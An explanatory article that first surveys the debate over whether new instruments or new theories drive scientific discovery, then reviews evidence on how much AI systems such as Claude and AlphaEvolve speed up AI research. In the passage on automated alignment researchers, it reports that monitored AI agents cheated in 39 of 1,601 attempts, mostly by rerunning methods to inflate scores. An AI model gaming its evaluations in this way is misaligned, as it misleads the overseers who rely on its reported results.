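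Any count based on prizes also reflects the prize committee's preferences. Schindler cites earlier research showing that the committee was heavily biased against theory until the First World War, and that over the twentieth century about twice as many physics prizes went to experimenters as to theorists. This bias makes instruments look more important in Krauss's sample as well.

### How soon discoveries follow a new instrument

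The astronomer Martin Harwit argued in *Cosmic Discovery* (1981) that major astronomical discoveries tend to come soon after a new technology reaches astronomy. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss makes a similar claim about science in general. He finds that about one in six major discoveries reportedly involved a lucky moment. He argues that these discoveries came "shortly after" somebody created the tool that made them possible, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them too.

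The delay depends heavily on when a tool counts as new. Krauss cites the discovery of X-rays with a discharge tube in 1895. By then physicists had been using discharge tubes with Geissler's pump for forty years, and with Crookes's much better vacuum for about twenty. Krauss also cites LIGO, which detected gravitational waves in 2015, the same year its upgraded detectors began observing. But the original LIGO had started observing in 2002 and detected none.

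Radio astronomy is a good field for testing Harwit's idea. In *The exploration of the unknown*, Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues (2009) list discoveries from quasars to Jupiter's radiation belts. They conclude that these came from the right people using powerful new instruments, rather than from attempts to test a theory. All five are astronomers, and they wanted the next generation of telescopes to allow for unexpected discoveries.

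Some of their own examples suggest that having the instrument was not enough. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, while trying to find the source of unexplained noise in an antenna. George Gamow had predicted the radiation about twenty years earlier. According to a colleague, Robert Dicke could have detected it in 1946 with a simple device he had built to measure water vapour in the atmosphere. Hardly anyone remembered the prediction, so nobody looked. If people had paid attention to the theory, the discovery might have come almost two decades earlier.

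Theory could also delay a discovery. In 1968 the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory rejected a proposal to look for water molecules in space because calculations suggested the signal would be too weak. Another group then found a very strong signal with an antenna only 6 metres across. Kellermann and colleagues think astronomers could probably have detected the signal more than twenty years earlier with an 18-inch dish.

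### The growth of methods papers

Prize-winning discoveries are a tiny part of science. Krauss and colleagues instead studied 3.1 million ordinary papers from 1980 to 2019 in the natural sciences, medicine, engineering and agriculture. They trained a program to tell methods papers from others by the words in their titles and abstracts, using ten pairs of journals. One journal in each pair specialised in methods and the other did not, as with *Review of Scientific Instruments* and *Physical Review Letters*. The program classified about 94 per cent of papers correctly. They used it to estimate that the share of papers mainly about a new method had grown from about 20 to 40 per cent.

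The increase appears in every field and among both highly cited and rarely cited papers, so it is probably real, but its timing is less certain. Among the most cited 1 per cent of papers, the share rose by 3.4 percentage points a year between 1988 and 1991, compared with 0.1 points a year before 1988. A change this sudden might partly reflect how the database recorded abstracts or how scientists wrote them. Krauss and colleagues checked their results against a second database, but that database is comprehensive only from the mid-1990s, so it cannot confirm the jump.

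Many of these methods are software, statistical techniques or laboratory procedures. Krauss and colleagues attribute the increase largely to cheap computers, which made such methods easier to develop and share. The result shows that scientists publish more about methods than they used to, but not that more discoveries depend on them.

### The same scientists with and without a large facility

One study does have a comparison group. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 310,086 papers based on work at 88 large facilities, such as synchrotrons and neutron sources, with more than three million other papers by the same last authors, who usually lead the research team. Using the same last authors matters because facilities tend to give their limited time to scientists who are already successful.

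Zhang and colleagues called a paper novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. After they adjusted for field, year, team size and several other factors, papers that used a facility had a 37.9 per cent chance of being novel, against 36.4 per cent for other papers. The gap was larger in the health sciences, where the figures were 62.3 and 57.7 per cent. In the physical sciences, which most of these facilities were built to serve, facility papers drew on a slightly narrower range of fields than the same authors' other papers.

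An advantage of 1.5 percentage points is small for machines this expensive, but the machines may matter more than this suggests. Citing unusual combinations of journals is neither necessary nor sufficient for a major discovery. Scientists also apply to a facility when a project needs it, so the papers that used one address different questions from those that did not. The Higgs discovery, for example, has no counterpart made without the LHC to compare it with.

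### Where ten important tools came from

None of these counts records whether an earlier discovery helped to build the instrument. In 1962 and 1963, for example, Margaret Clark, a Cambridge student, noticed that some radio sources flickered within a second or two, which she could see because her telescope responded faster than most. Antony Hewish then designed a large telescope with an even faster response to study the flickering, and Jocelyn Bell discovered pulsars with it. A list of discoveries would show that pulsars depended on a new telescope, but not that a discovery made with an older telescope had shaped its design.

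*Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) describes the origins of ten methods and instruments that each led to at least four later Nobel-winning discoveries. Krauss used some judgment in choosing them. He included the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes millions of copies of a DNA sample, partly as a recent example, and left out the particle detector, a borderline case. The inventors were 34 years old on average, and eight of the ten tools came from people trained in more than one field. Krauss finds that the inventors were usually trying to overcome a practical limit of an existing tool, and takes this as evidence against the idea that theory drives science.

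He also stresses how cheap the tools were. He estimates that six of the ten first versions cost less than $1,000 in today's money, and that the first electron microscope cost about $2,800. These figures cover little more than the materials, and they are low mostly because the inventors relied on outside inputs that others had paid for. Kary Mullis said that PCR needed only a test tube, some simple reagents and a source of heat, but one of those reagents was an enzyme that biochemists had worked for years to discover and purify. Max von Laue's X-ray tube was cheap because others had already developed it.

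A limit of an old tool gives someone a reason to build a new one, but it is not a return link. Four of the ten seem to have one, if the discovery may come from an earlier instrument of a related kind:

| Tool | Discovery and the instrument behind it | What it supplied | Cycle time | Outside inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray diffraction (1912) | X-rays, found with a discharge tube in 1895 | the beam | 17 years | crystals, photographic plates |
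| Electron microscope (1933) | the electron, identified with a discharge tube in 1897 | the beam | 36 years | high-voltage engineering |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance (1946) | the response of nuclei to radio waves, found with molecular beams in 1938 | the signal | 8 years | radio equipment |
| Maser (1954) | ammonia's absorption of microwaves, measured by early microwave spectroscopy in 1934 | the amplifying material | 20 years | wartime radar, Einstein's theory of stimulated emission |

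In four of the other cases, Krauss describes a limit of earlier techniques but no discovery that went into the new design. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because the ultramicroscope could not measure small particles well enough. His student Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, because the ultracentrifuge also had limits. Archer Martin and Richard Synge improved on earlier chromatography, and Lawrence improved on earlier linear accelerators. Ronald Fisher's statistics came from mathematics and agricultural research, and are not an instrument in the sense of a device for observing or measuring.

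PCR is the hardest case to classify. Biochemists discovered the enzyme it depends on, but not by using an earlier technique for copying DNA, so PCR resembles the quartz clock more than the gas thermometer.

These verdicts are a matter of judgement and are not Krauss's. A looser rule that accepted discoveries made with any instrument would add PCR and perhaps others. A stricter rule that required a discovery to improve the same instrument used to make it would exclude all ten, because the first example of a tool cannot already have benefited from discoveries made with it.

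Instrument loops mostly appear in later improvements, so lists of inventions are a poor place to look for them. Lawrence's first accelerator did not come from research done with accelerators, but phase stability and stochastic cooling came from studying beams in them. A sample of improvements, such as von Hippel's 111 innovations, would be a better basis for a count. However, von Hippel recorded who built each one, not whether the idea came from something learned with the instrument.

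The lists also leave out failures. Krauss argues that discoveries become much more likely once a major new tool exists, but acknowledges that only published methods are visible. Even a complete list of discoveries would show only how many had needed a new tool. Finding out how many new tools led to a discovery would require a list of all the instruments built in a given period, including ones like the electron-lens correctors that for decades failed to improve on the best microscopes.

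## Whether instruments or theories drive scientific revolutions

Historians and philosophers disagree about whether the main cause of major scientific change is usually new concepts and theories (the *theory-driven account*) or new instruments and methods (the *instrument-driven account*), though hardly anyone denies that science needs both. They have mostly argued from individual cases because counts of discoveries depend so heavily on definitions.

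### Kuhn's case for theory

Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian, gave the best-known version of the theory-driven account in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. When too many results do not fit, the field enters a crisis, which ends when scientists adopt a new paradigm.

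Kuhn's best argument is that a result counts as an anomaly only if somebody expected a different one. The cold atoms in the laser-cooling experiments were surprising only because theory had set a higher minimum temperature. Theory also affects which measurements people make. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at Fifty*, Rees (2012) summarises Kuhn's view that what scientists discover depends largely on the questions they ask, which in turn depend partly on their philosophical commitments.

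Kuhn also held that a new theory changes what scientists observe. Chemists once thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. After Antoine Lavoisier, they took the same experiments as evidence that burning uses up oxygen. Kuhn compared the change to seeing a rabbit in an ambiguous drawing that had looked like a duck. Supporters of the two theories may also use the same words with different meanings, which leaves them no neutral language for comparing the theories. Kuhn called this incommensurability.

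Kuhn was reacting against the logical positivists of the 1920s, who thought that observations accumulate steadily while theories come and go. In *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, the historian Peter Galison (1988) thinks the two sides had more in common than they realised. Each ranked either observation or theory above the other, and Kuhn's book first appeared as part of the positivists' own encyclopedia.

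### Price and Dyson on tools

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist and historian who looked after instrument collections at Cambridge and Yale, argued that new techniques, often developed for other purposes, open up fields that theorists then have to explain. The Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price* describes his last major lecture, in 1983, as a tribute to the unsung people "with brains in their fingertips" behind many breakthroughs.

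Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 fits this view well. It came out of an argument about twitching frogs' legs, and chemists then used it to break compounds apart. Shapere traces two lines of research from it, one leading to theories of chemical bonding and the other to Michael Faraday's and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Particle detectors also have mixed origins. In *What can particle physicists count on?*, Galison mentions cloud chambers derived from weather stations and spark chambers built with armour plate from scrapped warships.

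In a talk reproduced in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, the physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven concept-driven revolutions in five centuries, compared with about twenty tool-driven ones. He associated six of the seven with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, and the other was quantum mechanics. Dyson said that a new concept explains old things in new ways, while a new tool reveals new things that need explaining.

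Dyson's tally is weak evidence. Nobody can check it, because he named only two of the twenty, Galileo's telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of DNA, and said he would not attempt a full list. He also assigned Copernicus and Galileo to different categories, although many historians would treat them as part of the same revolution. And he unfairly described Kuhn's theory as resting on quantum mechanics alone, when Kuhn also relied on chemistry and relativity.

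Elsewhere Dyson was more even-handed, saying that the concept-driven and tool-driven pictures are both true and both incomplete (quoted in *Kuhn and Galison*, 2019). In Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar suggests that the balance depends on the field. Physicists can often work from first principles, but molecules and cells are too complicated for that, so chemists and biologists have learned more from X-ray diffraction and magnetic resonance than from theory. Jogalekar thought a theory of how proteins fold was still to come, and AlphaFold has since predicted protein structures very well without such a theory.

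### Galison's three histories

Dyson treated Galison as the champion of tools, but Galison rejects any fixed ranking, including one with technology at the top. He divides physics into theory, experiment and instrument building. In *Trading Zone*, he notes that each has its own journals and conferences, and that few physicists move between the three. Each also has its own upheavals, which need not coincide. Galison compares this pattern to a brick wall, which is strong because the joints in one row do not line up with those in the next. When theorists adopt a radical new idea, experimenters usually test it with instruments they already trust.

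The lead can shift between experimenters and theorists. In the first years of high-temperature superconductors, experimenters were ahead, and theory counted so strongly against such materials that some experimenters studied them without telling their bosses. String theorists in the 1980s made progress with mathematicians, though they had no clear prospect of an experiment.

Galison uses the idea of a *trading zone*, borrowed from anthropology, to explain how such different groups can work together. In a trading zone, people agree on how to exchange things without agreeing on what those things mean. In one Colombian valley, for example, some peasants secretly had banknotes baptised, believing that the notes would come back to them with more money. They could still buy eggs from a shopkeeper who didn't share this belief. Similarly, a theorist may be certain that a particle exists while an experimenter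 treats it as one more thing to look for, and both can accept the result of the search.

### Hacking and Baird

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that experiment has "a life of its own" and does more than test theories. As Galison reports his view, physicists have to accept that electrons exist once they can manipulate them, but have much less reason to believe in things supported only by theory, among which Hacking included black holes and gravitational lenses. Galison replied that theoretical conclusions can be just as hard to avoid as experimental results, since black holes appear in the equations under almost any assumptions about matter. Astronomers now use gravitational lenses without being able to manipulate them, which supports Galison.

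Baird (2002), in *Thing Knowledge*, goes further and argues that devices contain knowledge just as words do. In the 1830s, for example, Thomas Davenport, a Vermont blacksmith, built an electric motor after studying an electromagnet designed by the physicist Joseph Henry. He learned from the magnet and worked with materials, not equations. Baird (1998), in *Encapsulating Knowledge*, gives a later example, a spectrometer that does the work of a skilled operator because its makers built the operator's skill into it.

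Philosophers usually define knowledge as justified true belief, so a motor can't hold knowledge because it has no beliefs. Baird responds by extending to instruments Karl Popper's notion of objective knowledge, which exists in books and theories whether or not anyone believes it. Borg also treats instruments as stored knowledge. The idea has a practical side even for those who reject the philosophical claim, since de Forest's pumped-out triodes worked better whether or not he understood why.

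### The theory inside an instrument

The main objection to the instrument-driven account is that people need theories to design instruments and interpret their readings. Popper thought theory dominated experimental work from the first plans to the finishing touches. Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher, denied that observations have any core that is free of theory. If this is right, a new instrument partly embodies a new theory, and its readings may not be an independent test of anything.

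The usual reply is that the theory behind an instrument is often not the theory under test. Phillips's group needed mechanics and a value for gravity to work out how cold its atoms were. The calculation did not rely on the theory of laser cooling, so the result could contradict that theory.

This reply does not always work. De Luc's test of thermometers rested on a disputed assumption about heat, and Regnault made more progress by assuming less. Experimenters therefore have to check for shared assumptions case by case. Theory-ladenness is a good reason to check, but it does not show that the checks must fail.

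### Galileo's telescope and Copernicus

Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, 66 years before Galileo's telescope, so the telescope cannot have started this revolution. Better instruments without lenses did help it. Tycho Brahe measured the positions of planets to within an arcminute or two, and Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits largely because his best circular model of Mars was off by 8 arcminutes. He would not have noticed this error with older, cruder data. But Schuster (2020), in *Galileo and the Telescope*, treats Kepler's discovery as an intellectual construction that depended on his metaphysics, and others with the same data could have kept the circles.

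The telescope then revealed facts that no one had been looking for. Jupiter evidently moved without losing its moons, which weakened the argument that a moving Earth would leave its Moon behind. Galileo also saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which would be impossible in Ptolemy's Earth-centred system.

Tycho had proposed a compromise in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. It predicts the same phases of Venus as Copernicus's system, so the telescope ruled out Ptolemy's system without proving Copernicus right. Telescopes gave direct evidence of the Earth's motion only in the 1720s, when James Bradley found that starlight seems to change direction slightly as the Earth moves. By then most astronomers had long accepted that the Earth moves, in large part because of Newton's physics.

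Astronomers also needed new ideas to interpret some observations. According to Rebus Community's *New Learning or Scientific Revolution?*, they accepted Jupiter's moons fairly quickly, but Saturn's shape confused them for half a century. Galileo thought it was three planets together. Christiaan Huygens proposed a ring in 1659, but he also had better telescopes than Galileo, so the idea alone does not explain his success.

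### Special relativity

Galison's account of the origins of Einstein's 1905 theory gives more weight to clocks than textbooks used to. Einstein worked at the patent office in Bern when inventors were trying to synchronise distant clocks by electric signals. Henri Poincaré, who came close to the same theory, knew the problem from mapmaking. The textbooks presented the theory as a simple generalisation from experiments that had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, and Galison calls these "potted" histories.

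Einstein defined synchronisation with a signal. If light leaves clock A at time t₁, reflects off clock B and returns to A at t₂, then B is synchronised with A if it read

(t₁ + t₂) / 2

when the light arrived. Since light has the same speed for everyone in Einstein's theory, people moving relative to each other will disagree about which distant clocks are synchronised.

Jogalekar (2010), in *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, gives this as an example of tool-driven science and says that Einstein "undoubtedly" wondered about station clocks on his way to work. That is a guess, and the clocks did not supply data. For a train 200 metres long moving at 20 metres a second, the disagreement is vL/c², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, far too small for any clock of the time to detect. The clocks may have supplied a way of thinking about time. Dyson seems about right in a remark on Quotewise that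 Einstein and Poincaré knew both the tools and the mathematics, but that neither alone led them to their discoveries.

Relativity is also a good test of incommensurability, because Kuhn used it as an example. Einstein, Poincaré, Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham disagreed about what mass was. Abraham and Lorentz thought an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Yet all four accepted that Walter Kaufmann could test their theories by bending the paths of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields. Abraham's theory predicted that an electron at 90 per cent of the speed of light would have 1.82 times its ordinary mass, while Lorentz's and Einstein's predicted 2.29 times. When Kaufmann's results favoured Abraham, Lorentz wrote that he was at a loss. Einstein doubted the measurements, but he analysed them in detail and designed a version of the experiment himself.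 Alfred Bucherer's measurements of 1908 supported Lorentz and Einstein.

The experimenters could compare theories that Kuhn thought were incomparable. But measurements of this kind could not distinguish Lorentz's theory from Einstein's, because their predictions were the same. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory largely because it explained the results from simpler principles and did without the aether, which supports Kuhn's view.

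### Quantum theory

Quantum mechanics, which Dyson classed as concept-driven, grew out of a measurement that did not fit an existing formula. In the 1890s physicists in Berlin studied the radiation from hot cavities, partly because the lighting industry needed a standard for comparing lamps. Wilhelm Wien's formula, in which the intensity at frequency ν is proportional to ν³e^(−hν/kT), fitted well at short wavelengths. In 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured far into the infrared and found that the formula failed there. Max Planck soon found that it fitted at all wavelengths if he replaced e^(−hν/kT) with 1/(e^(hν/kT) − 1), which gives Planck's law. Two months later he derived the law by assuming that matter exchanges energy in packets of size hν.

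At 1,500 K, Wien's and Planck's formulas differ by only about one part in ten million for orange light, but at a wavelength of 50 micrometres Wien's gives about 17 per cent of Planck's value. Physicists needed the infrared equipment to see the difference and Wien's formula to know that it mattered.

Johann Balmer found in 1885 that hydrogen's visible wavelengths follow a simple formula, 364.6 nanometres multiplied by n²/(n² − 4), and in 1913 Niels Bohr explained the formula with a quantum model of the atom. Philosophers have interpreted this history in opposite ways. Carl Hempel used it as a typical example of progress from facts to theory, while Imre Lakatos replied that theorists would soon have deduced the formula without Balmer. Bohr recalled that everything became clear to him as soon as he saw Balmer's formula, which makes Lakatos's version hard to believe.

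Galison notes that when theorists replaced Bohr's model with modern quantum mechanics in 1925–27, experimenters went on measuring spectra, specific heats and cavity radiation much as before. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that a revolution in theory disrupts the rest of science at the same time.

### Which came first

Kuhn explains why an error of 8 arcminutes or a missing −1 could matter so much, and why physicists chose Einstein over Lorentz. He says much less about how anyone obtained such good measurements. Dyson thought this was because Kuhn looked at science as a theoretical physicist and took the data for granted. Price and Dyson better explain the discoveries of Jupiter's moons and X-rays, which nobody was looking for, but a tool can also go unused for lack of an idea. Baird explains how people can improve a device without a theory, but not why they give up one theory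 for another.

Galison's scheme, which he describes as a field of "infinitely many central metaphors", fits all three cases best. But because it allows any order of events, it cannot predict which group will lead next.

Whether the instrument or the theory came first in an instrument loop also depends on where the history starts. If the history of absolute temperature begins with Regnault's measurements in the 1840s, the instrument came first. If it begins with Carnot's theory of 1824, theory did, and if it begins with the steam engines Carnot was trying to understand, a machine did. Adrian Wilson, in *Great Instauration*, finds a similar cycle in Francis Bacon's view, four centuries ago, that investigators refine both their questions and their techniques in light of how nature responds.

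The question makes sense for a single step. For example, Phillips measured the extra cooling before Dalibard and Cohen-Tannoudji explained it. For a whole field, it is more useful to ask what was lacking at a given time. Particle physicists had the idea of the Higgs boson decades before they had a machine that could detect it. Dicke had a suitable receiver in 1946 but no reason to look for the microwave background.

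Brooks found it difficult to decide whether technology had prompted physicists' research on electrons tunnelling through semiconductors. He describes how they pursued it well beyond any practical need, and how it led to the Josephson effect, the basis of the SQUID.

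## How much AI systems now contribute to AI research

AI companies use their own AI systems to help develop the next ones. Three measures of how much this helps are easy to confuse: the share of the work that AI does, how much faster staff work with it, and how much faster the models improve. Most of the published evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes Claude. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, but the best outside estimate is that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

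### The steps of AI research

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mixture of training text would make a model better at mathematics. They write code to prepare the text, train a small model on it, and compare its scores with those of a model trained on the usual mixture. If the improvement looks real, they try the new mixture on larger models. Engineers eventually combine many such changes in the next full-size model, which takes thousands of chips and weeks or months to train.

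As of late 2026, AI does some of these steps much better than others:

| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | suggests ideas and next steps | choose most goals and projects |
| Writing code | writes most of it | set the tasks and approve the results |
| Running experiments | runs hundreds of small ones with little help | decide which large ones are worth the chips |
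| Judging results | compares scores on reliable tests | interpret unclear results and look for cheating |
| Training the next model | speeds up software and prepares some training data | plan and supervise the training |

### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to a filing for the company's stock market listing reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Such figures depend heavily on what counts as code. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50 per cent of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared programs, but closer to 90 per cent of all useful code, including scripts run only once. Google's figure rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 75 per cent in spring 2026, according to TechSpot,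 but the two companies may count differently.

The filing also says that each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this doesn't mean that engineers got 45 times as much done. When Anthropic reported an eightfold increase earlier in the year, it said that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. The 130 employees in an internal survey put their gain at about fourfold, and TokenFeed reports that the company thought even this was somewhat too high. It seems unlikely that engineers then became several times more productive within months. More likely, code became so easy to produce that they used much more of it.

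### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025 to improve programs that a computer can test automatically. An engineer supplies a working program and a way to score it. Google's Gemini models suggest changes, the computer scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further suggestions.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit for a future AI chip. Finally, it made a kernel, a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip, 23 per cent faster. The kernel is used to train Gemini, and the improvement cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

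The saving was much smaller than 23 per cent because the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of the training time, if these figures are right. But 1 per cent of a very expensive training run is a lot of money. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve took days to do optimisation work that had taken experts weeks.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI can also carry out whole experiments when there is a good test of success. In one such test, CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

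*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that develop new training methods, which is harder than reproducing existing results. The agents worked on ten measurable alignment failures, in which AI systems don't behave as people intend. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

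For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results and tried again. The score for each test was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

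c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of c over three to five tests, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them.

For each of the ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the automated methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who worked on seven of the failures for up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic.

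The comparison favored the agents, as the paper acknowledges. They could learn from their results and try again, while the human researchers each submitted one idea and could not revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. The experiment is better evidence that AI can search through many methods cheaply than that it has better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150.

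The methods may also have harmed the models. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests could detect only large losses. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

A monitoring system caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the paper came from a confirmed case of cheating.

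In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is close to AI training its successor, but the experiment covered only one part of the training, and people had already built the model and the tests.

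### Choosing what to study

Many research decisions have no automatic test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one kind by asking AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

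The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with them 77 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near 50 per cent, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

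TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, avoided expert opinion by asking models which papers would gain citations fastest, but citations are also a doubtful measure of good research. Models did badly on both tests.

Models seem to do better with smaller decisions. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These decisions are probably easier than choosing a whole project because the researcher already has a goal and some results to work from.

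### How much research AI leads

In June 2026 the nonprofit Epoch AI proposed a way to track automation across the whole job of AI research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides that job into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5 it is fully autonomous.

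Anthropic adopted this scale and used its own models to do the rating. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. It collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

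Claude's ratings of its own contribution could be too high or too low. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these. Even an accurate share can mislead, because it can rise without research getting any faster. If Claude makes routine analyses almost effortless, staff will ask for many more of them, and Claude's share of the work will grow even if most of the extra analyses are of little use.

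### How much faster developers work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use it. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

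The AI tools in that trial are long out of date. METR began a second trial later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

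Companies often ask their staff for estimates instead, but the first trial showed that these can be far off. METR (2026) cited this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed the questions.

### Why faster coding need not bring equal progress

Imagine a ten-week research project. Writing code takes four weeks, waiting for experiments to run takes three, and choosing what to test and interpreting the results takes the other three. Speeding up some of these steps has the following effects:

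| What AI speeds up | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 weeks | none |
| Coding, 45 times | 6.1 weeks | 1.6 times |
| Coding, until it takes no time | 6 weeks | 1.7 times |
| Coding, 45 times, and choosing and interpreting, twice | 4.6 weeks | 2.2 times |

In general, if a step takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

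S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Once coding is fast, making it faster hardly helps, and doubling the speed of the thinking matters much more. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Finishing projects sooner also doesn't guarantee that progress speeds up by the same amount. Experiments need *compute*, the computer processing used to train and run AI systems. If a company's chips are already busy all day, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue of experiments. The additional projects may also be less promising than those researchers would have chosen anyway.

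The formula, however, assumes that people keep working in the same way. When code is quick to produce, they may use it to replace some of the slower steps, for example by testing several ideas instead of taking a week to choose between them. Thomas Kwa of METR has studied this using Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. If coding once took half of everyone's time, and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. The actual increase was far larger, so Anthropic's staff must have been using more code for each hour of other work. How much this speeds up research depends on how useful the extra code is, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

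### How much faster models are improving

The most direct estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, and staff numbers. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

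The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because its models are less specialised for these tests than its competitors' models.

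METR staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. If their guess is right, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI made the work roughly 1.6 times as fast. That is far below the 45-fold increase in code and below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had estimated.

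Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous. METR appears to have had little reason to flatter the company, since it received no compensation other than free use of Anthropic's models.

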